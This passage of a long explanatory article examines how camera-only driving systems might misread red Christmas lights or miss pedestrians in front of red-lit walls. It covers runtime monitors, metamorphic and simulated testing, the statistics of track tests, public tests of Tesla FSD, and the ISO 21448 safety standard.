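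s = √((1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²)

M is the number of models, pₘ is the score from model m, p̄ is the average score, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the models disagree. If five models give a real signal scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, s is 0.014. If they give a bulb 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, s is 0.30. Running five networks takes about five times the computing, and models trained on the same recordings may all have learned the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

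An end-to-end network that outputs only steering and acceleration has no class scores, so the first two formulas don't apply to those outputs. The other two can still work, since engineers could measure distances between the network's internal features or compare how hard several such networks would brake.

All four scores measure whether something is unfamiliar, not whether the car is making a mistake. A car may drive past a new kind of inflatable correctly while its monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that scores only the objects the detector reports also can't flag an object the detector misses, and detectors often miss unfamiliar objects.

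### Finding what the detector missed

A monitor can also check whether the detector has missed something. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built one for traffic signs in *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019). They noticed that when a detector misses a sign, some of its internal features often still respond strongly at that spot. Their monitor finds strong responses where the detector reported nothing, and a small network then classifies each one as a missed sign or something irrelevant.

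With a threshold of 0.5, their detector missed about 25% of the signs in clear Belgian test pictures, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. They compared their monitor with two alternatives. One was a separate classifier trained to recognise the detector's mistakes from its discarded boxes. The other classified those boxes repeatedly with parts of the network randomly switched off, and treated consistent answers as evidence of a missed sign. This measures disagreement with less computation than training several models.

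The table shows what share of each method's alarms were right when it was set to find 80% of the misses.

| Method | Clear | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's internal features | 90% | 89% | 77% |
| Separate classifier | 49% | 41% | 26% |
| Random switching-off | 29% | 13% | 9% |

The internal features were by far the best source of evidence. The monitor also did well on German pictures it had not trained on, where 91% of its alarms were correct in clear conditions. That share fell in fog, when the detector missed more. The extra misses alone should have raised the share of correct alarms, so the monitor got worse by more than the drop suggests.

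The 80% figure also appears to exclude some misses. Rahman and colleagues define it as covering spots where the features responded, so a sign that produced no response would not count as a failure of the monitor. The detector is an old design and the weather was artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current cars.

The idea could still help with the person in front of the red wall in the running example. The detector scored that person at 0.34, which is a trace that a monitor might recover. If clipping and later processing had removed the person's outline from the picture, the monitor might have nothing to recover.

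### Why most alarms would be false

When unusual scenes are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unusual scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unusual, 100,000 scenes contain 100 unusual ones and 99,900 ordinary ones. The monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

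If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car gets 18 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm about every three hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% while the monitor still caught 95% of the unusual scenes.

The same problem affects Rahman and colleagues' results. Their Belgian test set had 2,162 signs in 1,850 pictures, whereas many frames from an ordinary drive contain no sign. In clear pictures, the monitor gave nine correct alarms for each false one. If only one frame in 50 contained a sign and false alarms were equally likely in every frame, there would be 50 false alarms for every nine correct ones, so about 15% of alarms would be correct.

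Alarms are more often correct where unusual scenes are common. On a December evening in a street where one scene in 20 is unusual, half of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. Software could therefore consider the date, time and neighbourhood before reacting to an alarm, much as it can use a map to judge how likely a traffic light is.

### What the car can do with an alarm

Slowing down is the least disruptive response. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h. If the car never detects a pedestrian and hits them, it has 36% as much kinetic energy at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h. Driving 100 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about five seconds longer, so 18 false alarms an hour, each causing a slowdown of that length, would add about a minute and a half. The car would have to slow gently to avoid being hit from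 behind.

Handing over to the driver makes most sense when the camera image is degraded, because the driver has a separate view of the road. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking a person to take control if alarms become frequent. But drivers learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always false. That could be one reason Tesla uses a quieter yellow alert, though the company has not publicly explained the choice. A quieter alert is also easier to miss. NHTSA wrote in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in.

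A driverless car can ask remote staff for help. They see the road through the car's cameras, so they can do little when glare obscures the view. They can help much more with a decorated house, because anyone who sees a clear picture of light bulbs along a gutter knows what they are.

The number of remote staff needed depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. If a fleet of 4,000 cars sent every alarm to remote staff and each took 30 seconds to answer, the monitor with 5% false alarms would keep about 600 people busy at any moment. With 0.1% false alarms, that number would fall to about 23. Requests also tend to arrive together, because a power cut switches off many traffic signals at once and decorated houses light up on the same evenings.

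Staff could record their answer on the fleet's map so that later cars don't request help with the same bulbs. The record would need an expiry date, because the display will change or come down. It should also apply only to the bulbs, because silencing every alarm at that address would make later cars more likely to miss someone crossing in front of the house.

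## Testing with altered and simulated images

Monitors and remote staff deal with misreadings once the car is on the road. Developers can look for them earlier by editing recordings to add or remove lit bulbs. This gives them more images of decorated houses, which are rare, and lets them compare the same moment with the bulbs on and off, which they couldn't do by filming alone.

The developer still has to judge the result, but most recorded drives don't come with the correct output for each frame. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls it a major bottleneck in testing driving systems.

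### The metamorphic test

A metamorphic test can check a system without a known correct answer. The tester changes something in a recorded clip that should not matter, runs the system on both versions and checks that the output stays the same. If x is the clip, T the edit and f the system, the simplest rule is f(T(x)) = f(x).

In the running example, T adds red bulbs to a house set back from the road. Exact equality would be too strict, because scores and planned speeds always shift a little, so the rule needs three looser parts:

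- **No new traffic light.** Every traffic light that the system reports in the edited clip matches one from the original in position and colour.
- **No lost pedestrian.** Every pedestrian from the original clip also appears in the output for the edited one.
- **Steady speed.** |v′(t) − v(t)| ≤ 2 km/h at every moment t, where v is the planned speed in the original clip and v′ the planned speed in the edited one.

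The tester chooses the tolerance, here 2 km/h, and should run the unedited clip several times before settling on it. If the planned speed varies by 1 km/h between identical runs, a tolerance of 0.5 km/h would mostly flag noise.

A system that misses the same pedestrian in both clips passes this test, so the test can't replace labelled pictures. It can also flag sensible behaviour, since a careful driver might slow down near a decorated house just because children gather there. Someone has to look at each violation before calling it an error.

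In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) ran the published test most similar to the red-bulb test. They pasted an extra object into a photograph without covering anything, then checked whether the detector's other results stayed the same. Across eight detectors, four of them commercial services, the other results changed in 38,345 of 292,206 edited images, or 13%. In one street scene, a detector stopped reporting a cyclist and several cars after Wang and Su added a vehicle elsewhere in the picture. Those detectors are old, so the 13% is a poor guide to current ones.

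In a preliminary trial, objects pasted close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, while objects pasted at random positions caused 1,454. Testers should therefore try placing bulbs right beside a real signal or a pedestrian, as well as on their own. They would also have to change Wang and Su's rule, which ignores whatever the detector reports for the pasted object itself. That rule would catch a detector that misses a pedestrian once the bulbs are added, but not one that mistakes a bulb for a traffic light.

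### From base clips to causes

Suppose a developer starts with 400 night-time clips, each of a different house set back from the road. Some should include a pedestrian, some a real traffic light and some neither, because each part of the rule needs scenes in which it could fail. Editable clips may be hard to find. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, practitioners said that many of their scenarios are recorded logs they cannot freely modify.

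Each clip then gets five variants: red bulbs, red floodlights, inflatable figures, bulbs with floodlights, and all three together. The single changes help identify a cause, and the combinations can expose failures that no single change produces. Schmidt and colleagues similarly combined changes by adding their artificial fog to pictures of unexpected objects on the road.

Relighting an image works best on raw sensor readings. The reading under two lamps is the sum of the readings under each, until the sensor reaches its limit. If a wall reads 200 in the red channel under street lamps and red floodlights would add 6,000, the editor computes 6,200 and then clips it to 4,095, as a 12-bit camera would. The edited readings then go through the car's normal image processing. Tinting the finished picture skips the clipping and the processing, so it tests the detector on something closer to a wall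 painted red.

Next, the developer rejects any edit that changed more than it should have, for example by moving the kerb or erasing the pedestrian. The developer then runs the system on the original and every remaining variant, and software counts the violations.

To find the cause of a violation, the developer undoes the edit one change at a time. If the false traffic light disappears when the bulbs turn white, their colour matters. If it disappears only when the bulbs move away from the real signal, the surroundings matter too. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) automates a related step for simulated driving. It takes a run that ended in a collision, a red-light violation, a lane invasion or a stuck car, along with the logs and any evidence about the cause, and generates new scenarios that keep the suspected cause but vary the other conditions. If the new runs fail in the same way, the diagnosis is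 probably right.

### What 12 violations would mean

If all the edits pass the realism check, the 400 clips with five variants each give 2,000 runs. Suppose 12 of them break the rule, a rate of 0.6%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.31% to 1.05%.

But the 2,000 runs aren't independent, because the five variants of each clip share the same house, street and camera angle. If failures within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, the runs contain about as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 667 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 0.2% to 1.5%.

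It also helps to count the houses where violations occur. The 12 violations could come from 12 different houses, which is 3% of them, or from as few as three, which is 0.75%. Twelve houses would suggest a weakness that many scenes can trigger, while three would suggest a problem limited to a few unusual houses. A developer can get a reliable confidence interval for the violation rate by drawing 400 whole clips at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the rate each time.

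If a system fails at none of 400 houses, the true share of houses that cause a failure could still be as high as about 0.75%. All these rates also come from clips the developer chose, which may be much harder or easier than the houses that cars actually pass.

### Early tests and edited video

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, brought metamorphic tests to driving networks. They altered road pictures in nine ways, including brightness, contrast, blur, rotation, fog and rain, and checked the steering angle from three networks. Their rule was

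(θ̂ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ, which strongly affects the number of reported errors. The table gives the error counts for the simple changes (everything except fog, rain and combinations), with the researchers' filter for unsuitable changes kept at one setting.

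| Tolerance λ | Errors reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 6,778 |
| 5 | 330 |
| 10 | 3 |

The total was 6,339 with λ set to 5 and the fog, rain and combined changes included. The researchers checked these by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. About two-thirds of the total came from a single network in fog, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical network behaves.

The fog and rain were image filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports the criticism that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. It also describes a successor, DeepRoad, which generated snow and rain with a neural network. Standard corruption benchmarks, which also grew out of simple filters, apply a fixed list of changes, such as noise, blur and fog, at several strengths to a labelled set of pictures. This makes detectors easy to compare, but most of the changes affect the whole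 picture, so they can't reproduce a red wall behind one person.

Newer tools edit particular objects. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn traffic laws into three-part rules, such as: given that the car approaches a junction, when the tool adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. An image editor makes the change in one frame, and a video generator produces the following frames. A person would have to write a rule for decorations, since traffic laws barely cover them. It could read: given a junction, when the tool adds red Christmas bulbs to a house, then the car should keep its speed.

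Only 41% of the edited clips from Germany and 48% of those from California passed the tool's own validity checks. Most of the others failed because the requested change did not show up properly. Six small driving networks broke the rules in 9% to 28% of the valid clips, depending on the network and region.

Fifteen licensed drivers reviewed 118 of these clips and agreed with the tool's result 66% of the time. By the published percentages, they considered the car's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the cases the tool had flagged as violations. In one case, the tool added snow and flagged the car for not slowing down, but the drivers thought the original speed was safe. A developer with 12 flagged clips from the red-bulb test can expect similar disagreement over some of them.

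### Collections of real rare scenes

Real pictures avoid editing faults. CODA, a 2022 collection, has 1,500 road scenes with unusual objects for testing object detectors. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger set from Waymo for systems that plan a path directly from camera images. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with views from eight cameras.

Finding such scenes takes a lot of driving. In one batch of 6.39 million miles, automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles as unusual, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The categories include construction sites, animals and debris on the road, and unusual behaviour by pedestrians or cyclists. None covers strange lighting or decorations, though Waymo also searched its recordings for particular rare objects. Most of the rules rely on labels from Waymo's own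 detection and tracking software, so the selection could miss a scene that this software misread without any sign of an error.

The scoring suits emergencies better than small hesitations. For each scene, human experts rated three possible five-second paths on a scale from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the same score as one of these rated paths if it stays within a set distance of that path, and the score drops quickly beyond that distance. For a car at 50 km/h, the allowed distance along the road is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five.

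Suppose the experts give 10 to a path that holds 50 km/h past the decorated house, and a model brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared because of a red bulb. The model's path is 2.25 metres behind after three seconds and 6.25 metres behind after five. Those gaps are small enough that it still scores 10, although the car has slowed to 41 km/h by the five-second mark. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a path that would hit somebody.

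The entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. A good score on this set shows that a model plans sensibly in many odd situations, but it is weak evidence about whether the model misreads bulbs. The metamorphic test, with its 2 km/h limit, would be much more sensitive to a phantom signal.

### When the car's actions change the next picture

The tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that the recording continues regardless of the system's commands. In a closed-loop test, the commands move a simulated car, and the next image shows the view from its new position. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that open-loop scores cannot capture errors that build up as each command affects the images that follow.

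Suppose the glow of the house makes the system plan a speed 2% below its current speed, and it makes a new plan every half-second. In an open-loop test at 50 km/h, the system passes because each plan is only 1 km/h too slow, which is within the tolerance, and the next frame comes from a recording made at 50 km/h. In a closed-loop test, the car follows each plan, so each reduction starts from the already reduced speed. After ten seconds, the car is travelling at 50 × 0.98²⁰, or about 33 km/h.

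Closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions affect what it sees next, can also show that an error is harmless. A system might mistake a distant bulb for a traffic light, slow slightly and correct itself as it gets closer. An open-loop test, which lacks this feedback, would record the mistake as a violation.

A closed-loop run can hide a detection error. If the system fails to detect someone standing at the kerb, and that person never steps out, the run counts as a success because there is no collision. A check of single pictures would record the missed pedestrian. Single pictures also allow the original and edited scenes to be compared from the same viewpoint. In a closed-loop run, once the car in the edited scene slows down, its camera is in a different place from the camera in the original run, and that change of view could itself alter a detection.

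In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to repaint each frame from a driving simulator as, for example, a forest, a desert or a dust storm. The driving system steered by the repainted frame, and its commands moved the car in the original simulator, which then produced the next frame. Collisions were therefore calculated from the simulator's physics, not from the repainted images.

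In 108 runs with altered scenes, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as many failures as with the simulator's own weather and lighting. Tests of a more capable system in a simulated city then found 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions that earlier tests had missed. This result is the closest to the red-lit house, because changes in the look of the scene led a car to run red lights. None of the tests included decorations or coloured floodlights.

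### Generative simulators

Since 2025, several companies have built simulators that generate the whole camera view. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that produces both camera and lidar data and can show rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi feeds generated video to its own driving software in closed-loop tests, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026).

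*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how such a simulator works. The generator starts from one real or edited picture. It also receives a text description of the weather and lighting, a simplified 3D map with boxes for road users, and its own recent frames. The driving system plans a path, the simulator moves the car, and the generator draws the next frames. To test the red-lit house, a developer could edit the decorations into the first picture and let the generator carry them into later frames.

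NVIDIA found that pasting an unusual object into the first picture often caused visual faults and inconsistent movement, because the map contained no matching box. It trained another version of the generator with some boxes missing at random, so that it learned to continue objects from the picture alone. The generator could still gradually turn a red bulb into a traffic signal if it has learned the same shortcut as a detector. This is a guess, but a developer should watch the generated clip before attributing an error to the driving system.

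Three other limits matter for this scene:

- **Resolution.** The frames are 1,280 pixels wide. In the 120-degree front view, a 3-centimetre bulb would shrink below one pixel somewhere between 10 and 20 metres away. A separate telephoto view would show it from much farther off.
- **Reaction time.** In NVIDIA's comparison tests, the driving system made a new plan every 533 milliseconds, in step with the generator. A car at 50 km/h covers 7.4 metres in that time.
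- **Drift.** On a measure of how far generated video departs from real video, the score worsened from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five of a 20-second run. The house should therefore appear early.

Drift is hard to avoid in a closed-loop simulation. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that the driving model makes decisions from generated pictures while the generator builds on its own earlier output, so both drift further from anything in the recording. *HorizonDrive* (2026) notes that the generator's errors and the planner's errors compound.

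NVIDIA checked whether its results were believable by running four driving systems through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, an older simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. Both simulators ranked the four systems in the same order by number of incidents. NVIDIA overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so the order was fairly easy to get right. The comparison was also with another simulator rather than with real driving, and it counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the number of failures is right, which a developer would need to know to estimate how often bulbs cause braking.

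For phantom braking, the older kind of simulator may be better. NuRec's image quality falls sharply as the car moves away from the recorded path, but a car that brakes for a bulb stays on that path and only reaches each point later. A developer could record a real decorated house and replay the approach at different speeds. A generative simulator becomes more useful if the car swerves or if nobody has recorded the scene.

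### Failing on the edit instead of the scene

The main objection to all these methods is that a system may fail because of faults in the edited picture, such as blurred edges or odd textures, that no real house would produce. Baresi and colleagues compared three editing methods and found that the one that follows written instructions exposed the most failures, but people also rated its pictures the least realistic. In the least familiar conditions, one driving system failed 74 times with this method and 10 times with a method that repainted only the area outside the road. The researchers suggest that the unrealistic pictures may have misled the systems, but those pictures also differed more from the training data, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

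Researchers have several ways to check whether an edit has made a test image invalid, and each detects a different fault. Baresi and colleagues used software to compare the shape of the road before and after each edit, and discarded images in which it had changed too much. They then asked people to judge a sample of 108 pairs of original and edited images, and got a clear majority verdict on 87. The software had accepted 51 of those 87, and people considered 3 of the 51 invalid. It had also rejected 16 edits that people considered valid, which wastes effort but doesn't distort the results. Because this check covers only the road, a version for the red-lit house would also have to compare the pedestrian's outline and the real traffic light.

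Wang and Su tried to prevent faults while making their altered images. They cut objects from real photographs, chose ones that resembled objects already in the scene, matched their size and did not rotate or blur them. This would work for an inflatable snowman, but adding a glowing bulb would also require adding its light to the gutter behind it.

Researchers also commonly ask people to rate the images. The drivers who reviewed the *AutoMT* clips rated their realism 3.61 out of 5 on average. They found one clip with an added yellow roadside light blurry and unnaturally smooth, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the video generator. But an image that looks real to people can still contain artifacts that affect a neural network. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of generated simulators, lists the World-in-World benchmark as showing that visual quality is not the same as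 success at the task.

A control edit tests whether such traces affect the results. The developer adds the red bulbs and then removes them with the same tool, leaving a picture of the original house with any marks from the editing. If 2,000 runs with bulbs give 12 violations and 2,000 control runs give 10, the editing probably caused most of the 12. If the control runs give none, the bulbs are the more likely cause.

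Even then, the system might not respond to the edited bulbs as it does to real ones. A developer could test this by putting a car camera on a tripod, recording a few dozen decorated houses with their lights on and off, with the owners' help, and then editing each "off" picture to match the "on" one. If the system makes the same mistakes on the real and edited versions, the developer can place more trust in the other edited clips.

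## Testing on tracks and roads, and what the rules require

Edited clips show how the software handles a picture of the house. A physical test also includes the real lens, the light reaching it, the brakes and the driver. Each physical run costs far more than an edited clip, so these tests make most sense for scenes that have already caused problems in clips or simulation.

### A closed street with switchable lights

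To test the running example, a team needs a residential junction with a working traffic light that the city has closed for the night. A house front at the corner has red floodlights and strings of red bulbs on separate switches, and inflatable figures light enough to carry away. A soft, adult-sized dummy crosses the road on a motorised platform.

A real street is better than a bare test track because the car may depend on its map. In 2022, Tesla demanded that a campaign group, the Dawn Project, take down a video of tests with child-sized dummies. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's lawyers relied on the claim that FSD was "never engaged" because it needed map data and the test took place on a closed course, an objection that would not apply at a mapped junction.

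The team then runs three situations, each with the decorations on and off.

| Traffic light | Crossing | Correct behaviour | Error the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Empty | Drives through at its usual speed | Phantom traffic light or pedestrian |
| Green | Dummy crosses | Stops or slows in time | Missed pedestrian |
| Red | Empty | Stops at the line and stays there | Missed or misread signal |

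The team should group the runs in pairs, one lit and one unlit a few minutes apart, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which comes first. If it did all the unlit runs before midnight and all the lit ones after, the effects of dew on the windscreen or a tired test driver could be mistaken for an effect of the decorations.

The coin toss also makes the result easy to judge. Suppose the car brakes for no reason in eight of ten lit runs and in none of the unlit ones. If the lights made no difference, the car would have been just as likely to brake in the unlit run of each of those eight pairs, so the chance of all eight happening in lit runs is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. If the car brakes in only three lit runs and no unlit ones, the chance is 1 in 8, and the team needs more pairs.

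For every run, the team should record:

- what the system reported, from a video of the screen and, if the carmaker cooperates, from the car's own logs;
- speed, position and braking, from a separate logger;
- whether the system was on, every warning, and every time the driver touched a pedal or the wheel;
- the car's computer, software version, map version and settings;
- the brightness and colour of the light at the kerb, the weather and whether the road was wet.

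The driver also needs a fixed rule for using the pedals. In AAA's night tests, the Tesla did well partly because the driver released the accelerator after the warning. With a soft dummy and no cross traffic, the driver can leave the pedals alone until the run ends.

The team must define failure before the first run so that it can't choose a limit afterwards to get the result it prefers. On an empty crossing with a green light, a failure might be driving more than 5 km/h slower than the average for the unlit runs at the same spot. With the dummy, it would be any contact or any intervention by the driver. At a red light, it would be crossing the stop line. The team also needs to keep a separate count of errors that appear only on the screen.

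### Why a low failure rate takes 3,000 passes

A handful of runs can show that a car often fails, but showing that it rarely fails takes thousands. If a car fails in a share p of passes, the chance of N clean passes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the team needs enough clean passes to bring that chance down to 5%:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, N is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the rate gives an approximation, here 3,000. Each failure during testing raises N.

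| Failures seen | Passes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

At three minutes each, 3,000 passes take 150 hours, or 25 six-hour nights. That covers the lit runs in one of the three situations. The lit runs in all three would take 75 nights, and adding the unlit runs would double that to 150.

Even this standard is lenient. A car that missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would be far too dangerous to drive alone.

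Shorter tests can easily miss a fault. AMCI, an automotive research firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in 2024, and its drivers had to intervene more than 75 times. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* reports that the system could work flawlessly dozens of times in one scenario and then fail without warning. If a fault occurs on average once in 50 passes, a test of 24 passes has a 62% chance of missing it.

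The formula also assumes that passes are independent, but repeated passes of one house are not, and neither are edited variants of one clip. During a 100-day road test described by the University of Queensland (2026), a Tesla on FSD weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. A car that always fails at one bridge might never fail at the next. So 3,000 clean passes of one house give a failure rate for that house but little information about others. To learn about other houses, the team would need to test many different house fronts, which is why most of the testing has to use edited clips and simulation.

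### What an update does to the result

A software update can change any part of a neural network, so a result strictly applies only to the version the team tested. For example, a 75-night test that began in October 2026 would have overlapped with Tesla's move from version 14 to version 15.

Updates don't always change behaviour. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, ran 148 track tests with five Model 3s over four calendar years. The cars approached stationary vehicles and foam targets at 35 to 80 mph, by day and by night. Collision warnings stayed consistent across all software versions, even though Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone during that time. But a stopped car is one of the most familiar hazards, and an update that doesn't change the response to it could still change the response to a red-lit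 wall.

Other errors also remain after updates. Cannon (2026) reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* that AMCI repeated its 1,000-mile evaluation in 2026 and found much better vehicle control but persistent navigation errors.

After an update, a team could replay its recorded camera footage through the new version and repeat a few dozen paired runs on the street. This would reveal a large change, but the team would have to repeat the full number of tests before it could again claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

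### The painted wall and its repeats

In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla went through the wall at about 40 mph, while a car with lidar stopped. The lidar car also did better in the video's fog and rain tests.

Critics objected that Rober had used the basic Autopilot instead of FSD, filmed several takes, and borrowed the other car from Luminar, a lidar maker (Dnistran, 2025, *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*). Some Tesla investors claimed that Autopilot wasn't on at all. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points to footage in which Autopilot switches on during the approach and off a fraction of a second before impact. A log of the system's state would have shown when Autopilot was on.

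Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test with FSD on. A 2022 Model Y with the older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2 did not detect the wall in any attempt, and Paul had to brake. A 2025 Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and FSD version 13 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped every time.

Paul credited the newer technology, and he may well be right. But the two cars differed in cameras, computer and software, and PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) notes that the Cybertruck ran in fading daylight, which made the wall stand out more. It also describes Paul's wall as less convincing than Rober's. Alternating the two cars in the same light would have ruled out lighting as the explanation.

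The tests show that some camera-only Teslas failed to detect a solid obstacle that looked like open road. They have little bearing on decorated houses, where the main risks are a false signal and a person who blends into a wall.

### Fourteen runs with signs and dummies

In October 2025, Paul ran 14 tests of a Hardware 4 Tesla using signs, cones, dummies and, with a foot on the brake, his own son. According to Fan (2025), in *Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians*, the car passed bright yellow "slow down" signs without slowing, even with a sign in the middle of the road or a child-sized dummy beside it. The car's screen still showed the sign. The car slowed or stopped in most cases when a dummy crossed 75 to 85 feet (23 to 26 metres) ahead, but it hit the dummy when it crossed within 15 feet (4.6 metres).

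Paul concluded that there was not enough time to stop, but that depends on the car's speed, which the article doesn't give. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 1.4 metres to stop from 16 km/h and 8.8 metres from 40 km/h. The collision would suggest a slow reaction if the car was travelling at 16 km/h, but no system could have avoided it at 40 km/h.

Fourteen runs are also very few. Even if the car had passed all of them, its true failure rate could have been as high as 19%, and the runs covered several situations, so each was tested fewer than fourteen times. The runs are useful as a list of scenes to test properly.

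### Thirty on the sign, fifty on the screen

The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, came closer to a sound test. It drove a new Model 3 about 400 kilometres between 20 and 22 July 2026, according to the dates in The Brussels Times article *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes the method. The group made 59 passes, in dry weather, of 29 road segments with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. It recorded the software version (FSD v14.2.2.6), used the standard driving mode, set the speed offset to zero and switched off the function that adapts the maximum speed to the surroundings.

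| Type of road | Places tested | Places where FSD broke the limit | Average top speed where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h segments | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Residential zones, limit 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | 26 km/h |

The speeds in the table are averages of the highest speed in each segment. Several news reports gave 44 km/h as the car's average speed, which overstates how fast it drove. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) states, citing the World Health Organization, that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

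The car often read a 30 km/h sign correctly and showed it on the screen, but then displayed 50 km/h as the limit in force and drove accordingly. Auto.cz reports that the screen gave a wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h segments. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that an ordinary sign reader in a Citroën C3 got every sign right on the same routes, so unclear signs don't explain the errors.

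So the camera worked correctly, and the error arose later. An outdated limit in a stored map could produce this pattern, but nobody has established the cause. Similarly, at the decorated house, the system might recognise the real green light and still stop for another reason. A test therefore has to record both what the car reported and what it did.

With one car and 29 segments, the 95% confidence interval for the 55% speeding rate runs from about 38% to 72%. That range is wide, but even 38% is a very high rate of speeding. Johanna.be chose the segments and has a cause to promote, so the figure may not hold for Belgian roads in general. However, the group also published results in Tesla's favour. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) quotes its finding that the car "behaved cautiously and courteously around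 pedestrians and cyclists", though the car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". But if the screen shows the wrong speed limit, a driver who relies on it will judge the car's speed by that limit.

None of these public tests used coloured light or decorations. Testers could easily adapt the Johanna.be method by driving past a few dozen decorated houses in December, two or three times each with the lights on and off, and publishing the software version.

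### Hazards without a fault

Safety engineering for cars long concentrated on faults such as failed sensors and software bugs. A camera-only car that stops for Christmas lights may have no such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard at every level of driving automation, including driver assistance. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency", which means that the system's specification or performance is inadequate in some situation.

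ISO (2022) traces how such a weakness leads to harm. Applied to the running example, the chain looks like this:

| Step in ISO 21448 | At the red-lit house |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Red bulbs hang near a junction |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector relies too much on colour and glow |
| Output insufficiency | It reports a red traffic light |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes on a clear road |
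| Circumstances that allow harm | Another car is following closely |
| Failure to control the event | The driver doesn't press the accelerator in time |

The standard calls for developers to look for triggering conditions, test the known ones, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and keep monitoring after the cars go on sale. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to be set case by case. One example it gives is a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics.

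Its scope and introduction do not mention coloured light or decorations, but they list "diverse environmental conditions" among the inputs that a system may handle badly, which easily covers a red-lit wall. Because this duty is so general, somebody still has to think of a red-lit house as a possible problem. Until then, it is one of the unknown scenarios, for which a developer can only estimate the risk.

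A companion document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), takes a similar approach to trained models. It covers wrong outputs as well as hardware errors, and describes properties that a developer can use to argue that a model is safe. Its scope is just as general and excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO plans to revise both documents, which are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

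### The Dutch approval and the EU vote

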